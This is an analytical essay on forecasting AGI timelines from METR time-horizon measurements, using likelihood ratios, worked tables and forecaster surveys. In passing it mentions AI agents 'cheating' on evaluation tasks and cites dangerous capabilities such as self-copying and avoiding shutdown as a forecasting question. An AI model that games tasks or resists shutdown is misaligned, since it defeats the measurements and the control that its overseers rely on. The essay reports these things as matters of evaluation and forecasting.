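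Forecasters also need to decide which models count. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, but it doesn't promise to test every release. A checkpoint should therefore cover public models that METR has measured, with one deadline for the model's release and a later one for METR's result. Forecasters who make a claim about growth also need to specify which models the trend line covers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of that year. We can't tell from METR's 3.6-month figure whether that happened, because the figure also covers many older models.

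Very long horizons may not be measurable. Greenblatt expects them to mean little beyond an 80% horizon of one month and doubts that good benchmarks for such lengths will exist. One reason, from Cotra, is that a project of many months usually splits into pieces of a few weeks each, whereas a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people. If all long projects split cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project that well might itself be a two-month task. METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent parts, so it may find too few 4,000-hour tasks to resolve a checkpoint for late 2028.

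A usable checkpoint for November 2027 might be that the best models from at least two developers have 50% horizons above 230 hours on TH2, measured from single attempts with cheating runs scored as failures. The models would have to be public by 20 November 2027, and METR would have to publish the results by 20 February 2028. The threshold is the geometric mean of the 131 hours implied by the long-run pace and the 400 hours implied by the recent pace.

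If METR gives only a lower limit, the checkpoint resolves yes when that limit is above 230 hours. A limit of exactly 230 hours isn't enough, just as the "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't quite establish that the model had passed 16. If METR publishes only an 80% horizon, the matching threshold is 46 hours. If it publishes neither, the checkpoint is void.

Void checkpoints make forecasters of rapid progress look worse than they were, because METR is more likely to run out of suitable tasks when models improve quickly. Suppose fast and slow growth are equally likely, and METR publishes a number 50% of the time under fast growth and 80% of the time under slow growth. Only 38% of the checkpoints that resolve would then come from fast growth. Forecasters should therefore record why a number is missing. It is some evidence of fast growth if the suite ran out of hard tasks, but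 little evidence about AI if METR lacked staff time.

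## How much a result should move each camp

If METR reports a 50% horizon of 400 hours in November 2027, a forecaster has to judge how much likelier the recent pace (doubling every 3.6 months) now looks than the long-run pace (doubling every seven months), and how useful the pace is for predicting when AGI will arrive. People can agree on the first judgment and still put AGI decades apart because they disagree on the second. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, yet said the fast growth of early 2026 suggested a median of three years to AGI.

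### How strongly 400 hours favors the recent pace

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. A forecaster updates by multiplying the odds by this ratio. Someone who gives the recent pace a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. A result with a ratio of 4 in favor of that pace raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

For November 2027, the recent pace predicts 400 hours and the long-run pace 131, a gap of 1.62 doublings. The weight of a 400-hour result depends on how often a measurement misses by that much. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.64 doublings. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.93 doublings. When the result lands exactly on one of the two predictions, the ratio in favor of that pace is

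LR = exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

where Δ is the gap between the predictions and σ is the standard deviation, both in doublings. That gives about 4.6. A result of 230 hours, halfway between the predictions in doublings, has a ratio of 1 and should move nobody. Each doubling above or below 230 hours changes the ratio by a factor of about 6.5.

The ratio is very sensitive to the standard deviation because the formula squares it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. Adding that as a second, independent error raises the standard deviation to 1.52 doublings and cuts the ratio to 1.8, which is hardly worth reacting to.

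| Measurement | Standard deviation | Ratio at 400 hours, November 2027 | Months until the ratio reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same suite | 0.93 doublings | 4.6 | 15 |
| Four models, same suite, half the variance shared | 0.73 doublings | 11 | 12 |
| One model, with the systematic error added | 1.52 doublings | 1.8 | 24 |

The last row is usually too pessimistic, because an error that all models share mostly cancels between two results from the same suite. Such an error moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The full penalty applies only if METR switches to a new task suite without running some of the same models on both.

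The ratio of 4.6 is also a little too high because it treats each pace as an exact prediction. A forecaster who expects "about 3.6 months" would also accept 3.2 or 4 as consistent with that forecast. Adding half a doubling of uncertainty to both predictions reduces the ratio to about 3.3.

### The same result in two forecasts

The next step needs each camp's probability of AGI at each pace. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

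| | Generalist | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 if the recent pace continues | 15% | 70% |
| AGI by the end of 2030 if the long-run pace returns | 3% | 20% |
| Chance that the recent pace continues | 30% | 80% |
| AGI by the end of 2030, before the result | 7% | 60% |
| After 400 hours | 11% | 67% |
| After 131 hours | 4% | 43% |

The generalist starts at 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 3%, or 6.6%. The odds on the recent pace are 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 4.6 gives almost 2 to 1, or 66%. The new forecast is 0.66 × 15% + 0.34 × 3%, or about 11%. The bottom row uses the same steps but divides the odds by 4.6.

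A 400-hour result therefore leaves the two camps slightly further apart, at 56 percentage points instead of 53. A 131-hour result narrows the gap to 39 points, and nearly all of that change comes from the insider's forecast falling. The insider's forecast falls more after a slow result than it rises after a fast one because the insider already expected a fast result. If 400 and 131 hours were the only possible results, the insider would give 400 hours a probability of about 69%, and the likely rise of 7 points would balance the less likely fall of 17.

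Write q for the probability of the recent pace, and f and s for the chance of AGI by 2030 at the fast and slow paces. The forecast is

P = s + q · (f − s)

METR's result changes only q, so f and s limit how far it can move the forecast. Even complete certainty about the recent pace would raise this generalist's forecast only to 15%. Waiting until the ratio reaches 10 would give 13%, two points more than November's result gives. But if the generalist thought the recent pace implied a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 instead of 15%, the forecast would start at 14% and the same 400 hours would raise it to 28%. A better reason to connect horizons to AGI would therefore move a generalist's forecast much more than more precise measurement would.

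For the insider, the starting belief about the pace matters more. Insiders haven't always been confident that fast growth would last. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. An insider who gave the recent pace a 45% chance of continuing, instead of 80%, would start with an AGI forecast of 43%, and a 400-hour result would raise it to 59%. Kokotajlo also said that horizon growth at the same pace or faster would move him toward earlier dates, and it did the following April.

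### What horizon would be enough?

A forecaster can choose f and s by intuition, or derive them from a model of what long horizons lead to. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates what horizon and reliability a superhuman coder would need, and when AI will reach them. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task in a company's research as well as the company's best engineer, while working 30 times as fast and in many copies.

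Nobody knows the required horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, puts the group's extrapolation range at roughly 3 to 125 years. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, the milestone it now uses.

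With steady doubling from an 80% horizon of 8 hours in November 2026, the dates are:

| Required 80% horizon | Recent pace | Long-run pace |
|---|---|---|
| One work month | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| One work year | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| Three work years | October 2029 | June 2032 |
| 125 work years | May 2031 | August 2035 |

The requirements differ by a factor of 1,500, but exponential growth would cover that difference in about three years at the recent pace or six at the long-run pace. The latest date in the table is still about 12 years before the superforecasters' median for AGI, so a demanding requirement can't by itself explain why generalists expect AGI so late. They must expect the doubling to stop, or believe that an AI with a very long horizon on software tasks would still be far from doing every desk job.

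The table also shows whose 2030 forecast depends on the pace. By the end of that year, the 80% horizon would be about 50 work years at the recent pace and half a work year at the long-run pace. Forecasters who think one month is enough expect to see that horizon by then at either pace, while those who require 125 years don't expect to see theirs even at the faster one. The November 2027 result matters most to people whose requirement is between half a work year and 50 work years.

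Steady doubling is a simplification, and the AI Futures Project's own model does not assume it. In the model, growth in computing power can slow, AI can speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon is by default easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, removing that last assumption delayed the forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Without that assumption but with a doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. The choice of doubling time therefore shifts the date by about four years in that version, which is a large change for an insider but small compared with the gap between the camps.

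The same difficulty affects official plans. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments decide in advance which events should make them reconsider long timelines. One of their examples is AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. If that means a 50% horizon of 80 hours, it should happen by March 2027 at the recent pace and by June 2027 at the long-run pace. Reaching it would rule out a stall, but the dates are too close together to help much in telling which pace is right. An 80% horizon of the same length would be a far more useful trigger because its dates, November 2027 and October 2028, are 11 months apart. Their other example, AI automating more than half of AI research, requires no conversion from hours.

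### Models that leave the horizon out

Doubts about the required horizon have led some modelers to stop using it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa, forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If f now stands for that share,

log(f / (1 − f)) = v · log(E / E½)

E is effective compute, a model's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

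A rough version of the calculation puts 99% automation in late 2031. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, this raises the log-odds of automation by 0.9 a year. They must rise from −0.5 to 4.6 to reach 99%, which takes 5.7 years. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up research, new ideas getting harder to find and growth in computing power slowing after 2029, and its median is 2032.

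Kwa built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and puts little weight on the exact date. Kwa also claims that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In the model's sensitivity tests, only a combination of slow automation and steeply diminishing returns pushed the date past 2036. A 400-hour horizon would affect such a forecast only indirectly, as evidence that algorithms are improving faster or that automation follows more quickly than Kwa assumed.

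The AI Futures Project's preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds only three and a half months, while raising the required horizon from one month to 125 years adds more than three years at the recent pace.

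Nobody measures uplift well. If it started at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would end almost two years later. Company surveys give much higher figures but rely on employees judging their own speed. METR found that its controlled trial had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The horizon is a worse guide to automation than uplift but is easier to measure, so it remains useful for the first judgment even to people who no longer use it for the second.

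Kwa's doubts about what a years-long horizon would mean apply here too. A forecaster who sets the requirement at three years is guessing both the number and what METR would be measuring if it reported a three-year horizon.

### Lewis's objection to every capability scale

Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but ten more points on an exam can mean a small improvement or a huge one. Without equal steps, we can rank models but can't say how much better one is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

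The horizon has this problem too, even though hours are real units. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability in equal steps, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings avoids this absurdity, but Lewis points out that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks a model passes, at about one doubling for every six percentage points. This means the exponential curve and the steady climb in test scores are the same data on different axes.

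Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in task horizons may come more from how human completion times grow than from how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets further beyond their ability. A child learning multiplication would take enormously longer than a doctoral student to do the same mathematics, but we wouldn't usually call the student a million times better. If human completion times do grow this way, steady gains in an AI's ability would appear as exponential growth in its task horizon, which is measured in human hours.

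The objection applies to the second judgment, particularly to claims that AI is some fraction of the way to AGI. Nobody knows how much ability another doubling represents at horizons as long as the required 3 or 125 years. The first judgment is unaffected, because a forecaster can predict METR's next reading from a regular series of earlier ones without knowing how much ability each step represents.

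Lewis also thinks the speed-up in 2024 might be an artifact. METR's original suite combined tasks that take people seconds with tasks that take minutes or hours, and a long task resembles a chain of short ones. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps 36% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the chain 54% of the time. Steady improvement would look slow while models were mastering the short tasks and fast once they reached the long ones. Epoch AI's capabilities index also starts rising faster at around the same time, but many new mathematics and coding benchmarks appeared then, and Lewis thinks they may separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks did. He calls this evidence far from conclusive.

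Every recent model is already measured on the long tasks, so Lewis's artifact explanation gives no reason to expect the fast pace to end. If the explanation is right, a 400-hour result is more likely but is weaker evidence about AGI. A generalist persuaded by it might raise their probability for the recent pace to 60% and lower the chance of AGI at that pace to 10%. Their AGI forecast would still start at 7%, but a 400-hour result would now raise it only to 9%.

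### Why generalists see a weak link

Lewis prefers economic measures, such as employment and what customers will pay. He considers them the least bad because people already know why they care about them. Many generalists seem to have a similar instinct. The fullest record of their reasoning is *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute. The skeptics in that project, mostly superforecasters, assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Some also expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people after AI could do most mental work.

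The insiders' argument does have many steps. Horizons keep growing, so AI automates coding. Automated coding speeds up AI research, and faster research fixes whatever AI still can't do. The resulting systems then beat top professionals in every desk job at a tolerable price. Suppose there are four steps and all of them must hold. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 66%, and someone who gives each step 60% ends up at 13%. Those results are close to the 70% and 15% in the worked example, so moderate disagreement about each step is enough to produce most of the gap between the two forecasts. Multiplying the steps this way probably understates the insiders' case a little, because AGI could also arrive without one of them.

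Insiders reply that AI research is a special case because it resembles METR's tasks more than most jobs do, and because progress in it improves AI at everything else. Kokotajlo grants that current systems may lack important abilities, such as learning continuously on the job and learning from few examples. But he doubts that AI needs either one to speed up research dramatically, and he expects faster research to produce both soon afterwards. He adds that deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. That record is some reason to expect it to overcome the remaining limits, but we can't infer much from it about how long that will take.

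Insiders also point out that a generalist who would treat a 72-hour result as support for AGI in the 2040s must, to be consistent, treat a 400-hour result as evidence against it. The generalist can argue for a small change in the forecast, but not for no change.

### What happened when researchers asked both camps

The 2023 project tried to find out what would change people's minds about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not about the date of AGI. It brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

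Participants then looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the groups closer. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem likely to narrow it much.

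Jhrosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question. A skeptic who gives the catastrophe a 1% chance would move to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and to 0.4% if it didn't. The event would more than triple the skeptic's odds but still leave them far below the concerned group's. The researchers note that if a single question could be expected to settle the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. This work predates METR's time horizon, so it doesn't test horizon checkpoints directly, but it is a reason not to expect any one number to bring the camps together.

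A pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the same institute is much more directly relevant. In it, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, defined as effective compute growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

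Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters went to 18%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. The superforecasters' odds rose 2.5-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for the generalist in the worked example after a 400-hour result. AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench moved neither group much, partly because many already expected that to happen by 2027.

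That fits the idea that longer tasks are more informative to forecasters, although the month-long projects were also more open-ended and needed more originality than RE-Bench. A 50% horizon of one work month on TH2 would be a weaker result than the one in the survey, because most of METR's tasks are less messy.

The two groups no longer agreed when METR asked how a threefold acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly thought such an acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical constraints and human intervention to limit its effects. The medians are fragile because there were only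 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the pattern is plausible, since evidence about research tasks can settle a dispute about research speed while people continue to disagree about the consequences.

People's forecasts sometimes converge after they see a real result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated biological risks before and after learning how much language models had helped novices with laboratory work. Their later estimates fell in a notably narrower range. They also saw each other's forecasts, so some of the convergence may have come from deference.

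### Adding evidence about the link

METR's result changes only the probability of each pace, so the camps need a second result that gives evidence about the link to general work. The best candidate is OpenAI's success rate on its own two-to-four-hour tasks. It should be about 86% in October 2027 if horizons on messy work grow at the recent pace, or 70% if they grow at the long-run pace.

Suppose the generalist thinks there is a 20% chance that long horizons carry over to general work. At the recent pace, the generalist puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 55% if they do and 5% if they don't, which averages to the 15% forecast. Suppose the insider's 70% comes from an 85% chance that they carry over, with an 80% chance of AGI if they do and 13% if they don't. If the OpenAI result favors carry-over or the lack of it by the same 4.6 to 1, and the chances at the long-run pace stay fixed, both forecasts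 can move much further.

The table applies this to several possible results. The 2027 rows use the standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. The 2028 rows use 1.52, because a horizon in the thousands of hours would almost certainly require a new suite. All rows start from the November 2026 forecasts, so a forecaster who has already updated in 2027 shouldn't add the full 2028 move to that update.

| Date | Result | Ratio, recent pace to long-run pace | Generalist, from 7% | Insider, from 60% |
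|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 72 hours or less | 1 to 23 | 3% or less | 27% or less |
| November 2027 | 131 hours | 1 to 4.6 | 4% | 43% |
| November 2027 | 230 hours | 1 to 1 | 7% | 60% |
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 4.6 to 1 | 11% | 67% |
| November 2027 | 400 hours, OpenAI near 70% | 4.6 to 1 | 6% | 48% |
| November 2027 | 400 hours, OpenAI near 86% | 4.6 to 1 | 22% | 75% |
| November 2028 | 131 hours or less | 1 to 108 | 3% or less | 22% or less |
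| November 2028 | 430 hours | 1 to 9.7 | 4% | 35% |
| November 2028 | 1,320 hours | 1 to 1 | 7% | 60% |
| November 2028 | 4,060 hours | 9.7 to 1 | 13% | 69% |

The lowest results are marked "or less" because the calculation includes only two paces. A horizon of 72 hours in November 2027 would suggest a pace slower than either, so an insider should go below the 20% given for the long-run pace. A horizon of 1,200 hours that month would suggest that the doublings were getting faster, so both camps should go beyond their figures for the recent pace.

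If AGI hasn't arrived by November 2028, the insider would also have to account for that. If 20 of the original 60 percentage points covered the two years up to that date, the insider's forecast would fall to 40 out of 80, or 50%, even without new METR results. The generalist gave AGI almost no chance of arriving by then, so their forecast would barely have to change.

The results that should move the insider a lot are mostly disappointments: a horizon near 131 hours in November 2027, especially if several models agree, or one near 430 hours a year later. A horizon of 400 hours should also lower the insider's forecast by about 12 points if OpenAI's success rate is still near 70%, even though METR's number would match the insider's prediction exactly. The table has only one large move for the generalist, from 7% to 22%, and it requires both a fast-growing horizon and equally fast progress on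 a company's own messy work. AI that beat human researchers at open-ended month-long projects would probably justify another large move, since the superforecasters in METR's pilot more than doubled their estimate of a research speed-up when they assumed this.
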